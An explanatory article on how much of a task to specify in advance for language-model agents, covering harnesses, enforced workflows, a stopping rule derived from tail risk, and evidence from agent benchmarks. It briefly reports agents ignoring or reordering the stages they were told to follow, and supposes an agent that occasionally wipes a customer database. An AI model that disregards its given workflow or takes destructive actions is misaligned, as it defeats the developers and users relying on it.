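# Partial workflow specification for language-model agents: how much of a task to lay out in advance

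## Agents, harnesses and partly specified workflows

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. It works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing: the model works out how to make progress, acts through tools (such as by running a command or editing a file), and reads the outcome before it plans again. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no such loop, nor does a script that performs the same operations regardless of the results.

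A model only produces text. The harness is the software and instructions around it that turn the text into actions and shape how the agent works. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and give the harness six jobs: presenting observations to the model, selecting what goes into the limited text the model can read at once, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking or restricting the results. De Macedo's stricter definition, in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), requires a loop, tools, management of the model's input, and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. Many papers use "scaffold" to mean the same thing as "harness", but Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for added tools and memory. An evaluation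 harness is different software, which runs an agent on benchmark tasks and scores the results.

*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between workflow and guidance in the task-specific part of a harness. The workflow is an ordered list of sub-goals that specifies what the agent should achieve at each stage. Guidance influences how the agent acts within a stage. In one experiment, the prompt contained a fixed block of guidance, including advice to make the smallest change that passes the evaluation, followed by a numbered workflow whose length varied from one to ten steps.

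### One task, written three ways

Take a small program that converts dates and fails one of its tests. A developer wants an agent to repair it. With no workflow, the agent receives only the goal: make the tests pass. A ten-stage workflow for the same job might read:

1. Run the tests and save the error message.
2. Find the code that the error message points to.
3. Write a short script that reproduces the failure.
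4. List the possible causes.
5. Confirm one cause by printing intermediate values.
6. Edit the function at fault.
7. Run the script again.
8. Add a test for the repaired case.
9. Run the whole test suite.
10. Summarise the change.

The remaining version stops after line 3, so the agent runs the tests, finds the code, reproduces the failure, and then makes its own plan. Each numbered line is a specified stage. The ten-line workflow is a full specification because it covers the task from start to finish, and the workflow with only the first three lines is a partial specification. The remainder is everything after the last specified stage, and the agent plans and carries it out itself. Without a workflow, the remainder is the whole task.

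Real harnesses include shorter lists of the same kind. SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, comes with a four-phase plan: navigate to the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studies this plan. In practice, the line between workflow and guidance can be unclear. Wang and colleagues put "reproduce the failure" in their guidance block, whereas SWE-agent makes it a stage.

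The ten lines are probably harmless for many bugs, but line 6 applies only if the fault is in a function. If the real cause is an outdated time-zone library, an agent that follows the list will edit correct code. The first three lines rely on much weaker assumptions, because running a test and reproducing a failure make sense under almost any diagnosis.

In a May 2026 preprint (a manuscript made public before peer review), Wang and colleagues claim that specifying only the first stages of a workflow can give a higher pass rate than specifying all of them. The pass rate is the share of runs that end in a correct result. They call this strategy "partial harnessing". The preprint's direct evidence is a simulation and one case study, which is too little to show that the strategy generally gives a higher pass rate.

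The question of how much to hand over is older than language models. Wang and colleagues trace it to work on mixed-initiative interfaces, where Eric Horvitz asked in a 1999 paper on design principles when software should act on its guess about a user's goal and when it should leave the initiative with the user. In adjustable autonomy, a system varies its own independence while it runs. For *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe built software assistants that rescheduled their users' meetings. They found that a rigid choice between deciding alone and waiting for the human could fail badly, so their assistants planned sequences, such as trying to decide, delaying the meeting, then asking. Partial specification is cruder, because the developer fixes a single handover point in advance. It is closer in form to the partial programs used in hierarchical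 reinforcement learning since the late 1990s, in which a programmer writes a controller with some choices left open and a learning algorithm fills them in. Those gaps can be anywhere in the program, not just at the end. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) opposes all hand-built structure, arguing from the history of AI that building in human knowledge helps in the short run but loses in the long run to general methods that exploit more computation.

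### Workflows the agent is told, and workflows that code enforces

A developer can put the ten lines in the prompt and trust the model to follow them, or write them into the harness as code, so that the program runs the tests and blocks any edit to the source files until a reproduction script exists. "Workflow" covers both cases here. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* uses the word only for the enforced kind, in which models and tools run along predefined code paths, and contrasts it with agents, which direct their own process. In those terms, an enforced partial specification is a workflow that becomes an agent partway through.

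Telling the agent the plan is the weaker of the two methods. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models on real bug reports, under eight conditions, one of which had no plan. With the standard plan in the prompt, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever strayed outside the plan's four phases, but it often dropped some or took them out of order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so compliance may well have improved since. Such experiments are still hard to interpret, because an agent given ten stages in the prompt may carry out only six or seven, and a study that varies the list does not necessarily vary what the agent does.

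Enforcing the workflow in code removes that slack. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the usual construction, a fixed graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges pass control and data between them, with gates in front of irreversible actions. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that any task with a known structure belongs in such a program, though they concede that control by the model may suit exploratory work with no known structure. A model that must fetch and summarise eight web pages may fetch one twice and forget another, whereas a three-line loop will visit all eight. The program guarantees only that each stage runs, not that it goes well, so any of the eight summaries can still be wrong.

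Whether enforcing a workflow works better than instructing the agent to follow it can depend on whether the model reasons at each turn. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents procurement projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. The agent had to perform each eligible step exactly once. They varied only how the agent received the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps, keeping the model and the projects the same. Without step-by-step reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation, and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. An explicit instruction at each turn raised the figure to 84%, and a gate that refused forbidden actions raised it to 98%. With reasoning switched on, the results for the instruction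 and the gate no longer differed significantly.

The gate did well because code can check whether a step is finished or blocked. On a second benchmark, the agent had to judge from free text whether it was time to act, and enforcing that fallible judgement made a smaller model perform worse than it did with the bare conversation. In the date program, code can verify that the tests ran (line 1) and that the whole suite ran (line 9), but it can't verify in the same way that the agent has found the true cause (line 5).

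Wang and colleagues use both kinds. In their mathematical analysis, the harness enforces the order by revealing each sub-goal only after the agent has met the previous one. They test how many stages to use on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and there the prompt contains the complete numbered list from the start. Line 8 can therefore affect what the agent does at line 1, which makes the test a less direct check on the mathematics than it seems.

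### Recoverable runs and the product rule

A partly completed run is recoverable if some continuation from it still reaches the correct result. In the date program, a bad edit leaves the run recoverable as long as the agent can undo it, but overwriting the only copy of the original file may make the run unrecoverable. Wang and colleagues add that the continuation has to fit the rest of the workflow. An agent free to choose its next move might therefore recover from a state where an agent bound to lines 6 to 10 could not. Recoverability is also a weak property, since it requires only that a successful continuation exists, not that the agent is likely to find it.

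A run that ends in success was recoverable at every earlier point, because what the agent went on to do is itself a successful continuation. A run that is still recoverable after its last stage has, by definition, succeeded. (Wang and colleagues state this match between recoverability and success as a separate condition, "goal consistency", but it follows from their definitions.) Success therefore means staying recoverable through every stage, and its probability is a product:

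$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the run is still recoverable after stage $t$, given that it was recoverable after all the earlier stages. Suppose there are three stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Of 1,000 runs, 900 remain recoverable after the first stage, 720 after the second and 684 after the third, so the probability of success is 0.684. The stages don't need to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the run being recoverable after the earlier stages.

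Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The negative natural logarithms of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 are about 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051, which add up to 0.380, the negative logarithm of 0.684. A stage that never fails contributes zero, and a less reliable stage contributes more. The sum is useful because each stage has its own term in the total loss, so a developer can see how much one more stage adds.

In an illustrative calculation, each line of the ten-stage workflow has a 0.95 chance of leaving the repair recoverable. Full specification then succeeds with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. If the developer specifies only three stages, the chance of getting through those three is 0.86. If the agent then completes the rest with probability 0.8, the total is 0.69, and partial specification is better. If the agent completes the rest with probability 0.65, the total is 0.56, and full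 specification is better. The break-even probability for the rest is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 0.70, which is the chance of getting through the seven omitted stages had the developer specified them.

Qi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue for more structure. They reason that a model choosing its own steps makes a long series of decisions, each with some chance of error, and that the errors compound. The multiplication is correct in both arguments. Deleting line 6 from the list moves the work of repairing the code into the remainder, whose single probability already covers every decision the agent makes there. The two positions differ on the empirical question of whether a given piece of work is done more reliably inside a specified stage or outside one.

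Wang and colleagues define "tail risk" as the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent completes the remainder of the run, which is the "tail". Their rule for when to stop adding stages compares the cost of one more stage with the tail risk it removes. In finance, and in some work on the safety of agents, "tail risk" means the danger of an improbable event with very large harm, which is better called a rare severe failure. The two kinds of risk can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that fails to finish the date repair in one run out of five, but does no damage when it fails, has a tail risk of 0.22 in Wang and colleagues' sense. An agent that finishes 9,999 times in 10,000 and wipes a customer database the other time has a tail risk of 0.0001. A developer who looked only at that number would choose the second agent, so harm from rare events has to be argued separately.

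## The rule for when to stop adding stages

The earlier calculation for the date program compared a three-stage workflow with a ten-stage one and needed only one guess about how often the agent would finish the rest. Choosing among all possible stopping points requires more than one guess, because the agent's chance of finishing depends on how much work the workflow leaves to it. Wang and colleagues account for this by assigning the task a length.

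The task has length $L$, measured as progress towards the goal, and each specified stage covers the same length $s$. A workflow with $m$ specified stages therefore leaves a remainder of length $L - ms$. Wang and colleagues leave the unit of length abstract, so for a real task a developer would need a stand-in, such as the time a person would take. The number of stages $m$ ranges from 0 to $N$, the most that fit into the task. If $s$ doesn't divide $L$ exactly, even a workflow with $N$ stages leaves a remainder shorter than $s$.

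Two probabilities then describe a run. Let $q$ be the probability that one specified stage leaves the run recoverable, given that it was recoverable before, and let $r(d)$ be the probability that the agent completes a remainder of length $d$. (Both also depend on how many attempts the agent may make, which stays fixed throughout.) By the product rule, the probability of success with $m$ specified stages is

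$$P(m) = q^m \, r(L - ms)$$

The stage cost is $c = -\ln q$ and the tail risk is $k(d) = -\ln r(d)$. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the loss:

$$F(m) = mc + k(L - ms)$$

A lower loss means a higher chance of success, since $P(m) = e^{-F(m)}$. Each new stage adds $c$ to the first term of $F(m)$ and shortens the remainder in the second.

Suppose the workflow already has $m$ stages and the developer considers one more. The change in the loss is

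$$F(m+1) - F(m) = \big[(m+1)c + k(L - (m+1)s)\big] - \big[mc + k(L - ms)\big] = c - D(m)$$

where

$$D(m) = k(L - ms) - k(L - (m+1)s)$$

$D(m)$ is the tail risk that the next stage removes. The stage improves the chance of success exactly when $D(m)$ is greater than $c$, so the developer should keep adding stages only while that holds.

The rule also works without logarithms. With a current remainder of length $d$, the next stage helps if $q$ is greater than $r(d)/r(d-s)$. If the agent would finish a remainder of length 100 in 61% of runs and one of length 80 in 73%, the ratio is about 0.84, so specifying the next stage, of length 20, helps if more than 84% of runs come through it still recoverable.

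### Equal stages, and a remainder with no memory

The formula has a single $c$, so it requires every specified stage to be equally reliable. This is hardly true of the date workflow, where running the tests (line 1) almost never goes wrong but confirming one cause (line 5) easily could. If $c$ differs between stages, the sum of the stages' values replaces $mc$, and the developer compares $D(m)$ with the value for the next stage. That comparison is still correct for one step, but it is a poor stopping rule when a stage with a high $c$ comes just before a useful stage with a low $c$, because the developer would stop at the first and never reach the second.

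There is some reason to expect that some stages do more harm than others in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the fault that started each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The study counted the earliest fault that led to each failure, which pulls the median towards the start, and it used a language model for the annotation. Still, if runs tend to go wrong early, the opening stages could be the ones that do the most harm.

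Using a single $c$ also requires that adding a stage not change the earlier ones. Showing the whole list of stages in the prompt from the start can violate this condition, and Wang and colleagues accept that their rule doesn't apply when it does.

The term $k(L - ms)$ contains a second assumption. If a run is still recoverable, the agent's chance of completing the remainder is assumed to depend only on the remainder's length. A run that reaches line 4 with a clean reproduction script is therefore given the same chance as one that arrives with a script full of misleading output.

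Experiments by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give reason to doubt this assumption. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so only execution could fail. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true of larger models too, but largely not of models that reason before they answer. The assumption is therefore safer for reasoning models, at least for this effect, though a wrong diagnosis at line 5 can still mislead any agent that inherits it.

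When the remainder does depend on earlier work, the change in the loss includes terms besides $c$ and $D(m)$. In that case, Wang and colleagues recommend dropping the rule and estimating the success of each candidate workflow directly.

### Why success has a single peak

The rule so far depends only on the next stage, but a useless fourth stage could in principle precede a very useful fifth. Wang and colleagues exclude this case with a third assumption, that tail risk is convex in length. This means that each further stretch of work adds at least as much tail risk as the stretch before it, so $k(d) - k(d-s)$ never falls as $d$ grows. They also assume that $k$ is finite, never decreases with length, and is zero when no work remains.

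The proof, which is the core of their Theorem 3, is short:

1. Write $d_m = L - ms$ for the remainder after $m$ stages. Then $D(m) = k(d_m) - k(d_m - s)$.
2. As $m$ increases, $d_m$ gets smaller, so by convexity $D(m)$ either falls or stays the same.
3. The change in the loss, $c - D(m)$, therefore either rises or stays the same.
4. Once a new stage fails to lower the loss, no later stage can lower it either.

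So the loss falls, possibly stays level for a while, and then rises. The chance of success does the reverse, which gives it a single peak. The best number of stages is

$$m_{\text{peak}} = \text{the smallest } m \text{ for which } D(m) \le c$$

and it is $N$ if $D(m)$ exceeds $c$ at every step. If $D(m)$ equals $c$ exactly, then $m$ and $m+1$ stages do equally well and the rule takes the shorter workflow. The peak can also lie at either end, in which case the best workflow has no stages at all or as many as will fit. For a developer the useful part is step 4, since it means that the first stage that fails to pay for itself is the place to stop.

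The simplest alternative to convex tail risk is a constant rate of failure, which Toby Ord considers in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Success then declines exponentially with length and tail risk is a straight line, so every stage removes the same amount of risk. Under the rule, the best choice is either no stages or all of them, unless that amount equals $c$, in which case any number is equally good. A partial specification can beat both extremes only if the line bends upwards somewhere.

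Sinha and colleagues found such a bend in their running-total task. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

An error rate that grows over a long run supports the convexity assumption only if the handover resets that growth. If the failure rate instead climbs with the agent's position in the whole run, perhaps because the text it has to read keeps growing, the opening stretch is the safest part of the task. Specifying that stretch then removes the least tail risk, so $D(m)$ rises with $m$, while the proof requires it to fall.

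Plots of agents' success against task length also cannot settle whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these curves can appear to show a falling rate even when the rate rises inside each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks give evidence of a rising rate for some frontier models, but under assumptions that the data cannot verify. Where convexity fails, success may peak more than once as stages are added, so stopping at the first useless stage can be premature.

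### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers for a task of length $L = 100$ with stages of length $s = 20$, a stage risk of $c = 0.08$, and a tail risk of $k(d) = 0.00005\,d^2$. With this stage risk, a specified stage leaves the run recoverable about 92% of the time. An agent with no workflow has a tail risk of $k(100) = 0.5$ and succeeds in 60.7% of runs.

The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a stronger agent with half the tail risk.

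| Specified stages | Remainder | Loss | Success | Tail risk removed by next stage | Success, tail risk halved | Removed by next stage, tail risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 60.7% | 0.18 | 77.9% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.40 | 67.0% | 0.14 | 78.7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.34 | 71.2% | 0.10 | 77.9% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 0.06 | 75.6% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.34 | 71.2% | 0.02 | 71.9% | 0.01 |
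| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 67.0% | none left | 67.0% | none left |

For the first agent, the first three stages remove 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10, each more than the 0.08 that a stage adds. A fourth would remove only 0.06, so the developer should stop at three, which gives a 72.6% chance of success. In this example, full specification does better than no workflow but worse than three stages.

With a quadratic tail risk, the rule becomes a threshold on what is left. Writing $k(d) = ad^2$ gives $D(m) = as(2d - s)$, where $d$ is the current remainder, so another stage is worth adding while

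$$d > \frac{c}{2as} + \frac{s}{2}$$

Here $a$ is 0.00005 and the threshold is 50. The threshold does not depend on the total length $L$. A task twice as long would get eight stages and leave the agent the same remainder of 40, though its best chance of success would be only 48.7%. The developer is choosing how much to leave to the agent, and the number of stages follows from that.

The peak is also rather flat. The developer loses 1.4 percentage points by using two or four stages instead of three, and three remains the best choice for any stage cost between 0.06 and 0.10. A small error in the count therefore does little harm, but the best count is very hard to find by experiment. Detecting the difference between three stages and two would take roughly 15,000 runs of each (for 80% power at the 5% significance level), compared with about 240 runs of each for three stages and none.

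### When the agent gets stronger

The stronger agent in the table does best with a single stage. The first stage removes 0.09, slightly more than it adds, and the second removes only 0.07. The agent succeeds 78.7% of the time with one stage. A developer who kept the old three-stage workflow would get 75.6%, which is worse than giving this agent no workflow.

Wang and colleagues generalize from this kind of case that more capable agents need shorter workflows. They argue that these agents have lower tail risk on any remainder, so $D(m)$ falls to $c$ sooner. Lower tail risk isn't enough to establish this, because $D(m)$ is the difference between two values of the tail risk, and that difference can be larger even when both values are lower.

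Consider a weaker agent with $k(d) = 0.0035\,d$ and a stronger one with $k(d) = 0.00003\,d^2$. The stronger agent is more reliable at every length of remainder in this task. Each stage removes 0.07 of the weaker agent's tail risk, less than the 0.08 it adds, so that agent does best with no stages and succeeds 70.5% of the time. For the stronger agent, the first two stages remove 0.108 and 0.084. It does best with two stages, which raise its success rate from 74.1% to 76.5%. Stages help the stronger agent because it is excellent on short stretches but deteriorates on long ones, and the first stages shorten the stretch that remains, whereas the weaker agent fails at a steady rate regardless of length.

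The stage cost $c$ may also change. Halving $k$ while leaving $c$ at 0.08 assumes the agent has become better at working alone but no better at carrying out specified stages. That would be odd, because the same language model does both. If $c$ also halves, every loss in the table halves, and three stages are best again, now with 85.2% success. So a stronger agent needs a shorter workflow only if the tail risk that each stage removes shrinks faster than $c$. Wang and colleagues hold $c$ fixed, although by their own account it depends partly on how well a stage fits the agent.

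### The fewest stages that reach a target

A developer may not need the best possible chance of success. Stages take effort to write and to maintain, so a shorter workflow that is reliable enough could be preferable. For a target reliability $\alpha$, the rule is

$$m_\alpha = \text{the smallest } m \text{ for which } F(m) \le -\ln \alpha$$

For the first agent to meet a target of 70%, the loss must be no more than 0.357. One stage gives 0.40, which misses the target. Two stages give 0.34, which meets it, so two are enough even though three would be slightly better. A target of 75% requires a loss of 0.288 or less, but the lowest loss in the table is 0.32, so no number of stages will meet it. The developer would have to make the stages more reliable or use an agent that performs better without a workflow. The stronger agent meets both targets with no workflow.

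Because success has a single peak as stages are added, the developer can start with no stages, add more, and stop at the first workflow that meets the target. If success starts to fall before reaching the target, the developer can also stop, because further stages won't help.

The rule becomes simpler still if specified stages never fail, so that $c = 0$. The loss is then just the tail risk of the remainder, and an extra stage can never do harm. In the example, success for zero to five stages would be 60.7, 72.6, 83.5, 92.3, 98.0 and 100%. A developer who only wanted to maximise success would specify everything. A reason to stop early comes only from the target, and the developer specifies until the remainder is within the agent's reach:

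$$m_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{L - d_\alpha}{s} \right\rceil$$

Here $d_\alpha$ is the longest remainder the workflow can leave that the agent completes with probability at least $\alpha$, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the agent can complete the whole task at that reliability, $d_\alpha$ equals $L$ and the answer is zero.

In this limit, the rule is to add stages until the agent can manage the rest, then stop. This is probably the most intuitive version of the idea, and it is also how Wang and colleagues summarise their advice. But it gives too few stages when the stages themselves can fail. The first agent completes a remainder of length 80 with probability 72.6%, so for a target of 70% the simplified rule gives one stage. That stage fails about 8% of the time, which lowers overall success to 67.0%. The exact rule accounts for this failure rate and gives two stages.

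### Failures that differ in severity

The loss $F(m)$, like the tail risk it contains, depends only on the chance of success. It doesn't account for how severe a failure is or how much time and money a run uses.

This affects which stages the rule keeps. Suppose a developer considers adding a stage that backs up a customer database the repair will almost certainly never touch. The backup does not advance the repair, so it removes next to no tail risk, and it has a small chance of going wrong. The rule therefore rejects the stage because $D(m)$ is below $c$, even though the backup could reduce the loss of the database to a brief interruption. A developer who wants such a stage has to value it by a different measure, such as the one in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which gives high-risk outcomes more weight than common low-risk ones.

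## When a partly specified workflow can be the best choice

Whether a workflow that stops partway can beat both extremes depends on how the agent's tail risk grows with the length of the remainder. The worked example assumed that the risk grows faster as the remainder gets longer. The table below changes only the shape of this growth and keeps the rest of the example (a task of length 100, stages of length 20, a stage cost of 0.08). In every column, the agent has a tail risk of 0.5 on the whole task.

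| Specified stages | Success with convex tail risk, $0.00005\,d^2$ | Success with linear tail risk, $0.005\,d$ | Success with concave tail risk, $0.05\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 63.1% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 71.2% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The columns agree in the top and bottom rows because those rows depend only on the tail risk of the whole task and the cost of five stages. The rows in between depend on the shape.

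The linear column assumes a constant failure rate, so each stage removes 0.10. If each stage also adds 0.08, every stage helps and full specification is best. If each stage adds 0.12 instead, every stage lowers the success rate, which falls from 60.7% with no workflow to 54.9% with five stages.

Tail risk is concave when the failure rate falls as the work goes on. In the last column, a remainder of length 20 already has a tail risk of 0.22, nearly half that of the whole task, so the first three stages remove only 0.053, 0.060 and 0.071. A developer who follows the stopping rule compares 0.053 with 0.08 and specifies no stages. That gives 60.7%, although full specification would give 67.0%. The gain comes entirely from the last two stages, which the developer never reaches and which remove 0.093 and 0.224. Specifying three stages, the best choice under convex tail risk, is now the worst.

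With linear or concave tail risk, the better of full specification and no workflow always does at least as well as any partial workflow, so a developer can skip the rule and compare only those two. If the stages cover the task exactly, full specification beats no workflow when $Nc$ is less than $k(L)$, which in the example means a stage cost below 0.10.

### What success rates on longer tasks imply

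Most of the evidence on the real shape comes from METR, a research non-profit that times human professionals on software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. The length of a task is the time a human needs for it. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of length, and reports the length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, which it calls the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula. With horizon $h$ and slope $b$, it amounts to

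$$r(d) = \frac{1}{1 + (d/h)^b}, \qquad k(d) = \ln\!\big(1 + (d/h)^b\big)$$

Writing $u = (d/h)^b$ and differentiating twice gives

$$k'(d) = \frac{b}{d}\cdot\frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad k''(d) = \frac{b}{d^2}\cdot\frac{u\,(b - 1 - u)}{(1+u)^2}$$

Tail risk is convex where $k''(d)$ is positive, which requires the slope $b$ to exceed 1 and $u$ to be below $b - 1$. Since the success rate is $1/(1+u)$, the second condition means that the success rate must be above $1/b$. With a slope of 1.25, for instance, tail risk is convex only at task lengths where the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time. If the slope is 1 or less, tail risk is concave at every length.

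The measured slopes are close to 1 and mostly below it. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. On a logistic curve with slope $b$, this ratio is $4^{1/b}$, so a ratio of four means a slope of 1 and a ratio of six means a slope of about 0.77. Zhao refitted METR's data and got point estimates from 0.88 to 1.11 for five leading models on the 170 tasks of METR's first release, and from 0.61 to 1.01 for ten leading models on the 228 tasks of the second.

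GPT-5 appears in both sets, with a slope of 1.11 in the first and 0.79 in the second. With the higher slope, its tail risk is convex up to about 17 minutes of human time, while its horizon is 121 minutes. A partial specification could then be best only if it left the agent at most those 17 minutes of work plus the length of one stage, so the workflow would have to cover nearly all of a two-hour task. With the lower slope, no partial specification could be best. Whether one can be best for GPT-5 therefore depends on the task set, and Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes.

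Toby Ord's view has moved in the same direction. His constant-rate model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* predicts that the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, or about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the model after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, for which tail risk is a power of length:

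$$k(d) = (d/\lambda)^a$$

Here $\lambda$ is the scale and $a$ is the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 makes tail risk concave. The shape estimates cluster around 0.6 for agents and are about 0.37 for humans. The square-root column in the table has a shape of 0.5, which lies between these estimates, so it is a plausible case. If these curves described the remainders of a single task, a developer should usually specify everything or nothing.

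The curves are least trustworthy for short task lengths. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord points out that their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. A developer deciding whether to specify the last few stages of a task needs to know the agent's reliability at these short lengths.

Simple curves may also miss bends in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI systems to the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs again. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the logistic baseline. On such a curve, tail risk starts rising more steeply at about 30 minutes. For a one-hour task, specifying the stages that bring the remainder down to half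 an hour would remove a good deal of risk, and specifying the next few would remove almost none. A partial specification could therefore be the best choice here, although the plain logistic fit with a slope below 1 rules it out.

### Different tasks are not remainders of one task

All these curves compare different tasks, but the stopping rule depends on an agent's success on shorter and shorter remainders of the same task. This difference can reverse the advice. Suppose half of a developer's tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.002 per minute and the other half 0.02. Pooled success is 63.6% on 50-minute tasks and 47.7% on 100-minute tasks, so the first 50 minutes appear to add 0.45 of tail risk and the next 50 only 0.29. The pooled tail-risk curve is concave even though the curve for each task is linear. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* warns in a footnote that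 a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look like this.

A five-stage workflow with a stage cost of 0.08 succeeds on 67.0% of the 100-minute tasks, compared with a pooled 47.7% when the agent works alone. The workflow raises success on the hard tasks from 13.5% but lowers it on the easy ones, which the agent completes alone 81.9% of the time. The developer would therefore do better to sort the tasks by difficulty than to use the same length of workflow for all of them.

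Repeated runs of the same task give some information that a single pass over many tasks can't. If an agent fails at a constant rate, two runs of a task both succeed about as often as one run of a task twice as long. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. If the failure rate rises during the task, the two lengths are closer together. For the five leading models in METR's first release, Zhao estimates that the ordinary horizon is only 1.2 to 1.35 times the two-run length, which suggests a rising failure rate and therefore convex tail risk.

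That result would favour partial specification, but it is fragile. It requires, among other things, that task difficulty vary equally at every length and that a task of a given length behave like the opening of a longer one. In the second release, it holds for only three of the five models with runs from separate batches. When Zhao excludes tasks whose length is an expert's estimate, leaving only those METR timed with human attempts, none of ten models shows a clear rise. Two runs of a task might also agree simply because human time is a loose measure of what is hard for an agent. Zhao therefore proposes testing agents on nested openings of one task. Nested endings would be more useful for the stopping rule. One could start the agent at line 4 of the date program and again at line 7, from the same good state each time, and measure how often it finishes.

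Two sets of experiments vary the length of one kind of task, with opposite results. In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, errors became more frequent as the task went on, which fits convex tail risk. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services, where an agent has to renew expired credentials, repair rejected requests and return a final answer. Across 19 models, success was 93% on single subtasks and 74% on chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed. Tail risk therefore rose from about 0.07 to 0.30, roughly fourfold for twenty times as many subtasks. If the excluded chains are counted, success on the long chains falls to 61% and tail risk rises about sevenfold, still well below a linear rise.

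Some of that shortfall comes from how the benchmark works. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of only 14 calls, because the grader checks only the final answer and the earlier subtasks that affect it. A chain of 20 is therefore much less than 20 times the work of one subtask. The final subtask also changes with the length of the chain.

After the same exclusion, 77% of failing runs had brought the simulated services to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer. A workflow that specifies only the opening stages hardly reduces that risk, because the delivery is always in the unspecified remainder, however short that remainder is. A developer with this problem would want to specify the delivery itself.

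### Whether the agent starts afresh

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models how accumulating text affects an agent's failure rate. The task is a chain of steps. Each step adds text that later steps must read, and its probability of failure depends on how much has accumulated. If the logarithmic loss at each step grows in proportion to the accumulated text, the tail risk of $d$ steps grows roughly with the square of $d$, as in the convex column. The model is stylised, but it shows why a handover has to clear the accumulated text, so that the new agent starts with only the task and a summary.

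In the convex example, five successive stretches of an uninterrupted run carry tail risks of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. If the agent starts afresh after each handover, specifying one stage removes the 0.18 stretch. If it keeps the full record, specifying one stage removes only the 0.02 stretch, because the later stretches are as risky as before. With the full record, success for zero to five stages is 60.7, 57.1, 56.0, 57.1, 60.7 and 67.0%, assuming that the stage cost doesn't rise with the amount of text. Partial specification is now the worst choice instead of the best, although the agent, the task and the stage cost are the same as in the convex column. Clearing the record also has drawbacks, because writing the summary takes effort and the summary may omit something the agent needs.

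Poor recovery from mistakes may also contribute to a rising failure rate, but it isn't enough to cause one by itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts because agents seldom detect and undo early errors. But if every step has the same chance of a fatal error, the failure rate is constant, even if every mistake is fatal.

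Tail risk curves upwards with the amount of work left if errors take time to cause failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe runs in which one step introduces an error, a later step may repair it, and an unrepaired error may lead to failure. An agent that starts from a clean state has no errors yet, so its failure rate begins near zero, rises as errors build up, and then levels off. Under this description, tail risk is convex when little work is left and almost linear when much is left, but an agent that inherits an error starts with a higher failure rate than one that does not, even with the same amount of work left.

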